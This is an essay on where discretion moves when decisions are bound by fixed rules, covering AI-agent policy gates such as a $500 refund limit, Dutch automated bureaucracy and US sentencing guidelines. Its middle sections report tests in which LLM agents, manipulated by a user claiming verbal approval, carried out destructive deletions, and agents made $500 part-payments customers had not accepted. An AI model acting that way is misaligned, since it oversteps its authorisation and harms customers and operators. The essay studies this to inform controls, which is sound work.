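# Where discretion goes when oversight of AI systems is made mechanical

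## Discretion, rules and mechanical controls on AI

Companies and governments increasingly control AI systems with fixed rules that a computer applies the same way every time. Some rules set a numerical limit, and others list the tools a system may use. Many apply to AI agents, in which a language model acts through other software, for example to change a customer's record or pay out money. *Understanding Cedar policies*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, gives the example of a company that wants only one employee, John, to process refunds, and only refunds of $500 or less. A few lines of code check every request against those two conditions before it reaches the refund tool.

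The code treats a refund as whatever passes through the refund tool. If the agent gave a store credit with some other tool, a different rule would apply, or the system would refuse the request because nobody had written one. So whoever divided the company's payments into tools decided part of what counts as a refund, and the agent decides another part each time it picks a tool. The agent also supplies the amount, since the software reads it from the agent's request. The programmer's choices matter too. The code requires an amount below 500, so it blocks a refund of exactly $500, which the company meant to allow. This is a small mistake in a teaching example, but a customer owed exactly $500 would have the refund blocked without any manager having decided to block it.

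### Discretion at the front line

All of these people, and the agent, have some discretion, meaning room to choose between permissible courses of action. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2025) takes its definition from Davis (1969), who described an official's freedom "to make a choice among possible courses of action and inaction". A police officer who lets a speeding driver go uses discretion just as much as one who writes a ticket, but leaves less of a record.

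Students of government usually start with Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). A street-level bureaucrat is a public worker, such as a teacher, police officer or welfare clerk, who deals directly with citizens and has substantial discretion over their cases. These workers have too many cases and too little time, so they develop shortcuts for sorting people into types and deciding who gets attention first. Managers cannot watch most of this. Together, the shortcuts used across an agency determine what citizens actually receive, which is why Lipsky argued that workers' decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

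Writing more rules does not necessarily reduce discretion. Lipsky found that an agency's rules can pile up and conflict until nobody could follow them all, so workers choose which to apply, and that choice is itself discretion. *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Social Work and the (Exaggerated) Death of Discretion* (Evans and Harris, 2004) also argues that more rules can create more discretion, as part of a long dispute over whether managers had stripped social workers of their judgment. Lipsky noted some limits to this argument. For example, officers on traffic duty or handling gun permits have little discretion.

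Two of Lipsky's cases involve rules that were supposed to leave workers no choice. In one, American veterans' hospitals had a rule against treating outpatients. Doctors could still see veterans who were due to be admitted, for example to do blood tests before surgery, under a category called Pre-Bedcare. Few veterans in that category ever became inpatients. The hospitals then introduced an official outpatient programme. One hospital took 148 patients into it in five months, while its Pre-Bedcare numbers fell from 122 to 73, and 51 patients moved directly from Pre-Bedcare to the new programme. Lipsky inferred that doctors had been treating outpatients all along and recording them as future inpatients.

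The other case is from Boston. In December 1968 the city's housing authority, under federal pressure to integrate its projects racially, adopted a "1-2-3 rule". Staff could offer an applicant places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates, and anyone who refused all three went to the bottom of the waiting list. Many staff wanted to go on favouring their traditional clients, who were elderly, poor and white. They read the rule's exceptions generously and told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies. Files went missing, and staff could help an applicant simply by finding the right one. Some building managers did not report their vacancies. This account has no before-and-after numbers like the hospital's, so it is weaker evidence about how much discretion survived, though it is richer on where it went. (The doctors were helping patients and the housing staff were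 defeating desegregation. Discretion that survives a rule can do either.)

### Rules, standards and mechanical controls

Lawyers distinguish rules, whose content is settled in advance, from standards, whose content stays open until somebody has to judge an actual case. "Refunds above $500 need a manager's approval" is a rule, and "Refunds must be reasonable" is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice between them largely as a matter of cost. Rules typically cost more to write, while standards cost more to use, both for people working out what they may do and for whoever judges them afterwards. A company whose agent handles thousands of refunds a day therefore has an obvious reason to do the work once, when drafting a rule. Whoever drafts it still has to exercise judgment, but early, about cases that have not happened yet.

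Judgments made in advance miss some cases. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes front-line officials as caught between two duties, to treat everyone alike and to respond to each person's circumstances, with no objectively correct balance between them. An algorithm that follows predetermined rules cannot adapt to a new or marginal case. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that denies a benefit to anyone out of work for more than six months. The rule is easy to understand, but it may still discriminate against women who took maternity leave.

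A mechanical control is the strictest form of rule. It gives the same output for the same recorded inputs, with no judgment when it is applied. When engineers put software that works this way around an AI system, they call it a deterministic layer. One common type is the policy gate, which allows or rejects an agent's proposed action before the agent can carry it out.

Mechanical controls have real advantages. A computer can apply a rule faster than an official can, and it treats the last customer of the day the same as the first. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the product page for the software behind the refund rule, promises consistent enforcement no matter how a developer has built the agent, and a log of every decision for auditors. It also promises that users will find it harder to get around the control by manipulating the agent.

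That last promise matters for language models because a model may follow its instructions one time and break them the next in response to a clever message. Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested six models on a user who first asked for ordinary support and then demanded the urgent deletion of some accounts, claiming that a manager had approved it verbally. A destructive action went through in 23 of 60 trials when the agent had access to the administrator's tools, and in none when software kept those tools out of reach. Although the researchers work for the company that sells the control and tested a simulation of it, the result is unsurprising, since an agent needs access to a tool to misuse it.

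### The parts of a mechanical control

A guarantee that the same recorded inputs will produce the same output covers only one step of a working control. The steps, in order, are the facts, the category, the rule, the exception route and the log.

A person or system has to record the facts in the form the rule requires, a stage that government offices call intake. *WenSight-Decision-1 for Direct Decisions under E-commerce Rules* (2026) gives an example in which a $60 refund, against a refundable balance of $80, should go through if the checks on ownership, permission, currency and disputes all pass. If permission is unknown, the right response is to ask for more information, and if the record confirms that there is no permission, it is to refuse. A confirmed freeze over a dispute sends the case to a human. Whether permission is recorded as "unknown" or "no" may depend on how thoroughly someone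 checked.

Discretion next enters through classification, because the category given to a case, tool or action determines which rule applies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a policy for agents with seven classes of action, including reading, updating, ordering and paying. The software uses an action's class to look up its spending limit. When the instruction comes from a trusted user, an "update" below its limit runs without human review, while every "order" goes to a reviewer, whatever its value. If a change to a standing order could be classed as either, the choice of class, whether made by a person or a model, determines whether a human reviews it.

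The rule itself operates only after that. In public agencies that automate routine cases, the system's designers hold the discretion at this step, which scholars call system-level bureaucracy. They also decide what the rule leaves out. The refund code in the AWS guide checks one request at a time, so two refunds of $400 would both pass. AWS also offers rules that keep a running total within a session, but a designer has to think of adding one.

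A rule also leaves room for choices within its limits. In another test, Stettler and colleagues had a user demand an immediate $1,200 refund from an agent with a $500 limit. The right response was to pay nothing and refer the request to a human. No refund above $500 went through in 60 trials, though only one attempt ran into the limit. In nine trials, however, a model made a $500 payment that the limit allowed but that the customer had not agreed to accept in place of the full sum.

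An exception is an authorised departure from the rule, such as a waiver, an override or a referral to a human reviewer. A workaround is an unofficial way to reach a result that the rule was meant to prevent or delay. The hospitals' Pre-Bedcare category began as an exception, and doctors turned it into a workaround. Exceptions need staff. The policy with seven classes sends all orders, payments and deletions to review because nobody can reverse them, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* identifies the resulting review queues as a drawback. A reviewer with a long queue and little time is in much the same position as Lipsky's welfare clerk, and will probably develop shortcuts too.

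Finally, a complete log can still omit the judgment behind a decision. Goldsmith and Yang cite a Dutch study from 2007 of computer systems for allocating subsidies. The systems recorded what social workers decided but not how much discretion they used. Similarly, a log may record a $480 refund and the fact that the rule allowed it, but not why the amount was $480.

### Who has to answer for the decision

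A good log does not settle who is accountable. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor or superior. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens counts the possibility of consequences as essential, because without it the actor is only providing information. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* divides the relationship into similar steps.

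Neither transparency nor control meets this definition of accountability, though people often offer them in its place. Publishing a log is transparency, which helps a forum but does not create one. A spending limit is a form of control, which directs conduct beforehand without requiring anyone to explain anything. An organisation can have both and still have an accountability gap, in which a decision causes harm and no one can be made to explain it, answer for it and bear consequences.

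Mechanical controls make such gaps more likely by spreading a decision over many people. Outsiders then cannot work out who contributed what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. For a wrongly refused refund, the contributors include whoever defined the tools, wrote the rule, recorded the facts and reviewed any appeal. A forum can avoid this problem by holding the whole organisation or its head responsible, but then the person who made the choice may never have to explain it. Rystrøm and colleagues likewise find that hand-coded systems in government improve traceability but also diffuse accountability.

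### Three hypotheses

One hypothesis is that an organisation removes discretion from a decision by putting a mechanical control on it. Goldsmith and Yang describe scholars on the "curtailment" side of a long debate about government computing, who argue that automation removes the need for human judgment and so removes officials' power to use it.

A second hypothesis is that the rule moves discretion to another point in the process. Criminologists call this hydraulic displacement, because a liquid pressed down in one place rises in another. Goldsmith and Yang favour a version of this view for AI, drawing on Michel Crozier's 1964 work on bureaucracies, in which rigid rules push discretion towards whatever remains uncertain. Their paper is mainly conceptual, so it gives a reason to expect discretion to move but does not measure whether it does.

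It is also possible that staff always shaped the outcome when they chose a category, and that the new rule only hides this discretion by making the final step look uniform. *Displaced Discretion*, a study of criminal sentencing, raises a similar worry that sentencing guidelines may hide disparities.

The three lead to different predictions, as the refund rule illustrates. Suppose a company introduces the $500 limit in June. If the limit removes discretion, similar customers should start to get similar results from the whole process, with no change in how staff and agents label payments or grant exceptions. If it moves discretion, refunds just under $500, claims split in two, or store credits should become more common from June onwards. If it only hides discretion, those practices should have been about as common in May.

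So the evidence has to cover the stages around the rule and start before the rule does, but it often doesn't. *Displaced Discretion* notes that data on prosecutors' decisions before conviction are so scarce that few researchers have tested the displacement theory. Sometimes researchers can make up for missing data by looking at what happens when a rule is lifted, as in the veterans' hospitals, where patients left the suspect category once doctors no longer needed it.

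Stettler and colleagues also ran the $1,200 test on agents that had the support desk's policy in their instructions but no software limit. Those agents made unrequested $500 payments in six of 60 trials, compared with nine of 60 for agents with the limit. The gap is small and the two set-ups differed in other ways, so there is little reason to think that the limit itself caused the part-payments. Without the comparison, the nine payments would have looked like a clear case of displacement.

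A rule could remove most of the discretion in a decision and move the rest elsewhere. A rise in exceptions after June could also be due to harder cases arriving in July.

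## Dutch student grants and traffic fines: judgment moves to system designers

Dutch agencies began automating decisions about individual citizens in the 1960s, so there has been time to see where their officials' discretion went. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced the handling of student grants and traffic fines from paper files to nearly full automation. They concluded that the computer systems' designers had become the new equivalent of front-line officials. This claim covers only what they call "decision-making factories", large agencies that handle thousands of similar cases under a legal framework. They left open whether the same change would happen in teaching, nursing or policing.

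### Student grants

For a long time the Dutch education ministry treated a student grant more as a favour than as a right. Officials had to establish that an applicant was gifted and poor, and they set the amount. If the parents were shopkeepers who kept no proper accounts, the official estimated their income. Officials knew most of their students, because the group changed little from year to year, and sometimes phoned them to ask how they were doing. A girl could get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Occasionally the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could afford an education. The main check was that a manager had to sign each decision.

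The first computers, in the mid-1960s, only stored records and printed the officials' decisions. But printing required standard templates, and templates only work if decisions fall into fixed categories. Once the office had categories, it could assess more cases by a standard method. The method determined which facts the office needed, so it could standardise its data collection too. Automating one step therefore pushed the office to formalise the steps before it, as did the growing number of applicants. By the early 1980s, the official was still formally responsible for the assessment but could do little more than accept or reject the decision that the computer proposed.

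In 1986 a new Student Finance Act set detailed rules for assessing applications, and a new agency took over the work. Its clerks typed in the students' forms, and the computer calculated and printed the decisions. No official considered an application unless the student formally objected, so the few people with real discretion worked in the objections and appeals department. Students complained about the service, and the clerks disliked how conveyor-belt their work had become. Around 1996 the agency reorganised again. Applicants increasingly entered their own data, and designers began work on a single system that would also get income figures from the tax authorities and personal details from municipalities.

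### Speeding fines

Until 1990 speeding was a criminal matter in the Netherlands. A police officer stopped the car and often gave only a warning if the driver seemed likely to take it seriously. Otherwise the officer wrote a ticket. If the driver did not pay, the case went to a public prosecutor, who could propose a higher or lower sum or drop the case. A driver who still refused to pay could end up in court. At each stage somebody could ask why the driver had been speeding and whether it had been dangerous. The police and prosecutors began buying computers in the late 1970s, but used them mainly to keep records.

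In 1990 the Netherlands moved traffic offences into administrative law, so a judge no longer had to assess each case. Now a camera usually photographs the number plate, police clerks enter the data, and a central collection agency, the CJIB, sends out the fine automatically. The fine for driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit is the same whatever the circumstances. An official with any discretion looks at the case only if the driver appeals to the prosecutor, and few do. Under the old system, a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a driver showed convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing, but the new law does not allow this.

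Officers no longer have any discretion over drivers caught by camera, as the first of the three hypotheses predicts. The police still choose where to put the cameras, and so which drivers risk a fine, but Bovens and Zouridis do not examine that choice.

### Street, screen and system

Bovens and Zouridis sort agencies into street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracies. In the screen-level bureaucracy, which falls between the other two, staff still handle cases, but through software that determines most of the decision.

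| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| What computers do | Record data | Assess cases | Run the whole process |
| Human part in individual cases | Full | Partial | None, unless a citizen objects |
| Key staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Legal rules | Open, with ample discretion | Detailed, with little discretion | Detailed, with no discretion for officials |

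The grants office took about two decades to reach the screen level, while traffic enforcement reached it in a single step in 1990. Both were still moving towards the system level when Bovens and Zouridis wrote about them.

Some laws are much easier to automate than others. A law with an if/then structure, such as "if the applicant is over 18 and earns less than this amount, then pay the grant", is easy to turn into a decision tree. The $500 refund limit has the same structure. Other laws state a goal, or list interests that an official must weigh against each other. A programmer can't calculate anything from these until somebody has decided how much each interest counts. Lawyers draw a similar distinction between rules and standards.

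Automation depends on the agency as well as the law. It is most worthwhile in a large, centralised agency where many people do similar work, and it needs lawyers and designers backed by managers who want efficiency. Once an agency has bought a system, pressure grows to make the law more detailed and the work more uniform, which makes the next system easier to build.

### What the designers decide

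Even a detailed law leaves gaps that someone has to fill before software can apply it, by choosing which definition to use, what a vague term means and how one process connects to the next. In the student grants system, designers turned the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm based on their interpretation of the law. An administrative court later rejected that interpretation. The error affected every student to whom that part of the algorithm applied, whereas an official who misread the same rule would have made the mistake only in his or her own cases.

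Designers also decide which databases to link. A grants system that takes income figures from the tax authorities works efficiently only if "income" means the same thing in both places, so somebody may have to change a definition that affects who gets a grant. *Digitaal disciplineren anno 2026*, Lokin's (2026) inaugural lecture on how legislators can keep control of digital administration, describes how such links can harm a citizen. A tenant loses his housing benefit because the population register shows a second person, whom he has never heard of, living at his address. Only his municipality can correct the register, and it is hard to prove that the person does not live there. Even if he proves it, the correction is not retroactive, so he cannot recover the lost benefit. The law lets agencies depart from the register's data, but they often stick to it rigidly.

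Designers have a different kind of discretion from the one officials had. A designer never meets the applicants and cannot easily favour one of them, but can change the outcome for a whole class of people. Bovens and Zouridis compare the work to drafting legislation and ask whom the designers answer to. Ministers and members of parliament had approved the budgets and the changes in the law, but they never openly debated whether the transformation was desirable.

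Bovens and Zouridis describe in detail the discretion that officials lost, though without before-and-after numbers. They give less evidence of the discretion that designers gained, and the travel-expenses algorithm is the only actual coding choice they report. They argue convincingly that designers must make many such choices, but they do not show how many there were or how much they mattered.

### Fairer decisions, and more rigid ones

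The loss of the old grant system is hard to regret. Officials looked out of the window to see which applicants had come by car, and they gave girls less money because girls could sew. Software does not check how applicants arrived, and it will not pay girls less unless somebody programs it to. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research from 2000 by Groothuis and Svensson, which found that the legal quality of decisions at comparable agencies rose strongly when they were fully supported by expert systems, programs that apply encoded legal rules.

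Most of the errors in that research came from cases where the software covered only part of the decision and officials relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis suggest that the screen-level bureaucracy may therefore be the worst of the three types for the rule of law. An official who approves a computer's proposals seems to offer a safeguard but may add little judgment.

Full automation is also more rigid. A driver who broke a traffic rule where the sign was missing gets the same fine as one who ignored a visible sign. Bovens and Zouridis regard this as a new form of arbitrariness, caused by ignoring relevant facts rather than by an official's bias.

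### The Dutch system twenty years on

*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes how Dutch agencies had linked their systems into chains. When a child is born, the municipality registers the birth and the data pass to the Social Insurance Bank, which prepares an application for child benefit. In standard cases the parents only have to check it. Computers decided 77% of these applications in 2014. They also decided about 90% of the 11 million income tax returns filed each year, and other agencies use the resulting income figures for their means tests.

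Those percentages measure how many decisions computers make, not how much discretion has disappeared. Child benefit for a family with complete Dutch records probably never required much judgment. Officials still handle the harder cases, such as when a child is born abroad and the data are missing, or when the law would be too expensive to code. Software selects many of these cases using fraud-risk rules. Officials still handle roughly a million tax returns a year, but the people who write the risk rules decide which ones.

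Zouridis and colleagues think that the discretion of technical staff has grown since 2000. At the CJIB, a small group of developers in a separate building proposes improvements to the system. Managers formally decide, but they choose from the developers' proposals. Agencies have also hired data analysts, who look for patterns that suggest fraud or show which debts are worth pursuing. *Voorbij de system-level bureaucratie* (2024), a Dutch article on these newer systems, describes such specialists as a "coding elite" who make trade-offs between public values out of public view.

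Jorna and Wagenaar (2007), however, concluded from a study of two Dutch cases that computers had concealed discretion instead of shifting it to these people, which fits the third hypothesis. As Zouridis and colleagues report, the study found that operational staff in system-level bureaucracies still had room to interpret rules and make choices, but their contact with the rest of the organisation had changed. Managers, lawyers and policymakers had dealt with these staff in person before automation, but afterwards relied more on written instructions, reports and management information systems.

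Each account may be right about a different kind of work. If a camera records the offence and software sends the fine, there are hardly any front-line staff whose discretion the system could hide. In more complex areas of law, staff still enter the facts, and Zouridis and colleagues accept that staff can shape the result through what they enter. Settling the question would require studying both the designers and the front-line staff of one agency, and Zouridis and colleagues call for more research on how technical staff and managers interact.

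### How far the pattern extends

Busch and Henriksen's review *Digital Discretion* (2018) concluded that the scope of street-level bureaucracy was shrinking as officials came to operate computers instead of meeting clients. More recent work gives front-line staff more influence. Northcott's review *Automating street‐level discretion* (2025) found that technology standardises work and helps managers monitor it, but that workers resist in various ways. In a study by Paraciani and Rizza (2025), front-line workers only partly used a new digital tool and kept their traditional relationship with clients.

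The most direct comparison across sectors is Putri and Syahrina's 2026 review of 21 empirical studies, *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*. Of five sectors, they place only employment services at the system level. Welfare, general administration, policing and the courts remain at the screen level. The one policing study, on advice about national security, found that officials had kept nearly all their discretion.

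This is weaker evidence against the Dutch thesis than it looks. The review has no category for tax and no study of traffic fines, so it largely misses the kind of agency the thesis is about. It includes only one study each of policing and the courts, and its four studies of employment services disagree. Portuguese counsellors kept using their own judgment, partly because their software relied on data from 2009 and 2010. Swedish and Polish officials still formally made the decisions, which would put them at the screen level by Bovens and Zouridis's definition. In practice they had little freedom, and Polish officials overrode the software in fewer than 4% of cases.

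The Polish case also raises doubt about who gains the discretion that officials lose. In 2014 Poland introduced an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups with different access to training, subsidised jobs and other help. Until then, local employment offices had largely chosen whom to help. There was too little money to help everyone, and the law's priority groups did not narrow the choice much because they covered about 90% of the unemployed. The labour ministry wanted more control but had no direct authority over the local offices.

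*Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) compared the algorithm with the legislation behind it and found differences well beyond those that normally arise in translating law into code. For example, the algorithm took account of people's willingness to move house or commute a long way, which the legislation did not include as a criterion. Much of the discretion behind these differences lay with the ministry and the employment services rather than with programmers or statisticians. In effect, the ministry used software to take decisions away from local offices that it could not give orders to.

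Discretion can also move to legislators. Putri and Syahrina describe an Estonian unemployment fund whose governing law is so strict that the fund has nothing to interpret when it decides a case. Some of the discretion in Dutch student grants probably moved to legislators in 1986, when the Student Finance Act spelled out the assessment. Who receives the discretion matters for accountability, because a parliament passes its rules in public, whereas a ministry or a programmer can put a rule into software without announcing it.

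### Checking the designers' choices

Bovens and Zouridis proposed several ways to bring designers' choices into the open. Before parliament passed a law, a review would show how the agency planned to computerise it and which policy choices that involved. Afterwards, an audit office or a separate regulator could inspect the systems. Agencies would publish their decision trees so citizens could check their own cases and challenge the reading of the law in court. Hardship clauses would let officials depart from the rule for people whose circumstances did not fit the algorithm. Panels of citizens would help agencies refine their systems.

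Publishing the decision trees has proved difficult because some agencies have no separate set of rules to publish. In the child-benefit and tax systems that Zouridis and colleagues describe, even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the software, because programmers had been adding to it for years.

Lokin cites Dutch court rulings from 2017 and 2018 about a government calculator that estimates how much nitrogen a farm or road will deposit nearby. The court found that the people affected knew too little about the calculator's algorithms and data to argue with the authorities on equal terms, and that judges could not properly review the results.

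The Dutch tax administration has developed a method that addresses the problem earlier. Its staff analyse a law rule by rule, document each interpretation, mark the places where somebody must use discretion, and test the rules on concrete cases before they go into service. Lokin thinks this helps but comes too late, because the work begins only after the lower house has passed the bill. If the analysis then turns up a vague term, the agency has to settle its meaning itself or ask for a delay.

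## US sentencing guidelines: did judgment move to prosecutors?

American criminal courts offer a better test of displacement than the Dutch agencies do, because researchers have counted what court officials did before and after sentencing guidelines took effect. These guidelines tell judges how long a sentence should be. Critics predicted early on that the discretion judges lost would pass to prosecutors, who choose the charges. Researchers have tested that prediction in Minnesota, the District of Columbia and the federal courts, with conflicting results.

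### How guidelines produce a sentence

For most of the twentieth century, American judges could impose almost any sentence the criminal code allowed, and for some crimes the code allowed anything from zero to 20 years. One judge might send a defendant to prison while another in the same courthouse gave probation for the same crime. Minnesota introduced guidelines in 1980 to make sentences more uniform, and in 1984 Congress created a commission to write guidelines for the federal courts.

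*Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (Starr and Rehavi, 2013) describes the federal guidelines as a grid. One axis is the offence level, which depends on the crime of conviction and on facts such as the quantity of drugs or the defendant's role in a group. The other axis is the defendant's criminal history. The cell where they meet gives a narrow sentencing range, such as 8 to 14 months. At first a federal judge could leave the range only for specified reasons. The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker* in January 2005, but judges must still calculate the range and usually follow it.

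Congress also writes mandatory minimum sentences into some criminal laws, such as ten years for trafficking a certain amount of crack cocaine. *Booker* did not change these, so judges still have to impose them, with few exceptions.

### One arrest, two ranges

Suppose the police stop a man who is carrying drugs to sell and find a gun in the trunk of his car. His drug offence and criminal record give him a guideline range of 8 to 14 months. The prosecutor could also bring a separate federal charge for crimes involving firearms, which adds at least five years to any other sentence. With that minimum added, he faces 68 to 74 months. The gun may have had little to do with the drugs, so a prosecutor could reasonably decide either way on the charge. Starr and Rehavi report that a lenient prosecutor may leave the gun out altogether, which lawyers call "swallowing the gun."

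The judge applies the rules correctly in both versions. The extra five years come from a classification that somebody else made earlier.

The designers of the federal guidelines tried to limit this problem by letting judges consider conduct that the prosecutor had not charged, so the gun could still lengthen the drug sentence somewhat. But judges depend on the lawyers for their facts. More than 95% of federal convictions come from guilty pleas, and plea agreements usually include a statement of facts that both sides accept. In a 1996 survey, only 8% of judges said they looked behind plea agreements somewhat or very frequently, and 25% said they never did.

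Critics therefore expected prosecutors to gain whatever judges lost. Starr and Rehavi think "power" is a slightly better word than "discretion" for what prosecutors gained. Prosecutors could already bring almost any charge they liked, but the charge now determined more of the sentence. About 75% of the district judges and chief probation officers surveyed in 1996 said that prosecutors had the most influence on final sentences. Guilty pleas also rose, from 87% of federal convictions in the early 1990s to 97% by 2004, which would make sense if prosecutors could promise defendants a more exact reduction in their sentence for pleading guilty. Prosecutors could thus have more effect on sentences while making the same choices as before the guidelines, so counting those choices would not reveal the change.

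### Bargaining around the federal guidelines

Stephen Schulhofer and Ilene Nagel did some of the earliest fieldwork on the federal guidelines, through interviews in four jurisdictions. They found that lawyers and judges followed the guidelines in most cases but got around them in a sizeable minority. The lawyers did this by bargaining over the charge, the facts, the factors that raise or lower the offence level, or the date of the offence, since the guidelines did not cover older crimes. The magazine Criminal Legal News cites a pre-*Booker* study, probably later work by the same pair, which found that the parties circumvented the guidelines in 20 to 30% of cases.

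If that estimate is right, the guidelines were followed in at least two-thirds of cases. But Schulhofer and Nagel did not choose their four jurisdictions at random. Their figure also has no earlier counterpart, because before the guidelines there was no sentencing range to get around. Lawyers made deals then too, so the interviews cannot show how much of the later bargaining was new.

Starr and Rehavi studied which defendants face charges that bind judges to a mandatory minimum sentence. They linked records from four federal agencies to follow cases from arrest to sentence, and compared black and white men, all US citizens, in cases from 2007 to 2009. Among men arrested for similar offences in similar circumstances, prosecutors were nearly twice as likely to bring such a charge against a black man. Black men's sentences were also about 10% longer after the researchers allowed for the arrest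 offence, criminal record and other characteristics. Half of that gap disappeared when they also accounted for the initial mandatory-minimum charges, and all of it disappeared when they instead used the minimum that the judge recorded at sentencing, a more complete measure.

Most earlier researchers had missed this because they compared each sentence with the guideline range. If the man with the gun in his trunk got 70 months, and another man arrested in identical circumstances got 10 months because his prosecutor ignored the gun, they would have found both sentences normal for their ranges.

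These results show that charging decisions matter a lot, and perhaps that they are unfair, though Starr and Rehavi do not claim to have proved discrimination. The records omit some differences between cases, and the data on initial charges were too vague to use in drug cases. The results also do not show that discretion moved from judges to prosecutors, because they include no cases from before the guidelines, when prosecutors may also have charged black men more harshly.

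*Booker* allowed the reverse test because it gave judges back some of their discretion. Judges immediately began departing from the guidelines much more often, yet Starr and Rehavi found no increase in racial disparity in sentences. Prosecutors brought more mandatory-minimum charges against black defendants right after the ruling, possibly in reaction to losing control over sentences. But the increase was short-lived, and Starr and Rehavi warn that ordinary monthly fluctuations could distort their estimates.

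### The cluster at 280 grams

The best evidence that prosecutors fit cases to a rule comes from crack cocaine cases. Until August 2010, 50 grams triggered a ten-year mandatory minimum. Congress then raised the threshold to 280 grams in the Fair Sentencing Act. *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing* (Tuttle, 2025) examined the quantity recorded at sentencing in about 50,000 federal crack cases from 1999 to 2015.

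Tuttle used a clustering test, which economists call a bunching test. Drug quantities should vary fairly smoothly from case to case, apart from bumps at round numbers. Nobody has a particular reason to deal in 280 grams. If cases pile up just above 280 once that number means ten years in prison, and did not do so before, somebody is probably adjusting either the drugs or the record of them. The comparison over time is essential because most thresholds are round numbers, such as 50 or 500 grams, where cases would cluster anyway. (A company could use the same test to look for payments just below an AI agent's spending limit.)

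The share of cases between 280 and 290 grams rose from about 0.5% before the change to about 3.8% afterwards, or roughly 300 extra cases in Tuttle's sample.

Prosecutors seem mostly to have moved cases up to the 280-gram threshold. Quantities between 50 and 280 grams became rarer, by enough to account for about 80% of the cluster (margin of error 48% to 114%). If prosecutors had instead been showing mercy, for example by recording 280 grams when they had evidence of 400 in return for a guilty plea, quantities above 290 grams should have become rarer, but they did not. The cluster was even larger among cases that went to trial, so plea bargains cannot fully explain it.

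Tuttle then looked for the stage at which the cluster first appears. Records of drugs seized by police show no cluster at 280 grams, so it is unlikely that dealers or police changed their behavior, but prosecutors' case files do show one. Prosecutors can influence the amount because the law counts all the drugs a defendant is responsible for trafficking, including drugs that nobody seized. An informant's testimony can add to the total, and each member of a conspiracy can be held responsible for the whole group's drugs.

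Between 20 and 30% of prosecutors account for the cluster. Those who had many cases just above 50 grams before 2010 tended to have more at 280 grams afterwards, and prosecutors who moved to another district continued the practice there. Some prosecutors were therefore already using this discretion before Congress changed the threshold, and they adjusted to the new one. At 50 grams, the practice was hard to distinguish from rounding. The pattern is partly displacement and partly an example of the third hypothesis, in which a rule hides discretion that already existed.

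The increase was 3.4 points for black and Hispanic defendants and 1.4 points for white defendants. Before 2010, the quantities recorded for the two groups between 60 and 280 grams were nearly identical, so a difference in the underlying crimes probably doesn't explain the gap. Each state's racial hostility, as measured by Google searches for a slur, accounts for most of it. Tuttle treats this as suggestive evidence of discrimination, because a comparison like this proves bias only under strong assumptions.

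In June 2013 the Supreme Court made the quantity harder to prove. Until then, prosecutors only had to persuade a judge that a figure was more likely than not correct. After *Alleyne v. United States*, if a case went to trial, they had to prove any fact that triggered a mandatory minimum to a jury beyond reasonable doubt. The share of cases between 280 and 290 grams in prosecutors' files fell from 9.1% in 2011–2013 to 6.8% in 2014–2016. (These shares are higher than those at sentencing, probably because many of the files list no quantity.) The share fell abruptly after the ruling, and Tuttle found no similar drop in June of other years. Some of the clustered cases had probably rested on evidence that a jury would have doubted.

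None of this means that the Fair Sentencing Act failed. It shortened sentences overall, and the clustering only reduced its effect.

### Minnesota before and after its guidelines

Miethe (1987), in *Charging and Plea Bargaining Practices under Determinate Sentencing*, complained that most researchers assumed discretion moved from judges to prosecutors and only described how. Minnesota was a good place to test that assumption because its guidelines restricted judges, while prosecutors faced no comparable limits. The guidelines set narrow sentencing ranges, specified whether an offender should go to prison, and allowed judges to consider only the severity of the crime and the offender's record.

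Miethe compared 1,273 felons convicted in 1978, two years before the guidelines, with 1,369 from the first 18 months under them and 1,738 from the following year. All came from eight counties that handled over 60% of the state's felony cases.

| | 1978 | 1980–81 | 1981–82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average severity of the most serious initial charge (1 to 10) | 3.84 | 4.05 | 3.97 |
| Felons with a charge dismissed in a plea deal | 33% | 32% | 39% |
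| Felons with a charge reduced in a plea deal | 13% | 9% | 8% |
| Felons with a deal over the sentence | 56% | 41% | 47% |
| Felons with any plea deal | 76% | 65% | 75% |

The severity of charges hardly changed, and charge reductions became less common. If prosecutors had been using new power to extract guilty pleas, we would expect them to have filed more serious charges and then bargained them down more often. Dismissals did rise in the last period, but only by six points.

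Miethe cared more about who got the deals, since the guidelines were meant to stop race, sex or employment from affecting sentences. Overall, these characteristics did not affect who got deals noticeably more than before. Unemployed felons became less likely than employed ones to get a deal over the sentence. But before the guidelines, prosecutors had been much less likely to make such deals with men who were non-white, single and unemployed, and that difference disappeared. Miethe concluded that displacement "is not inevitable".

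Miethe suggested several reasons for the restraint. Prosecutors work every day with the same judges and public defenders, who share views about what a crime deserves and can make work harder for a colleague who ignores those views. The larger prosecutors' offices had adopted at least informal policies on plea bargaining around the time the guidelines began. Prosecutors may also have held back because they expected to be regulated next.

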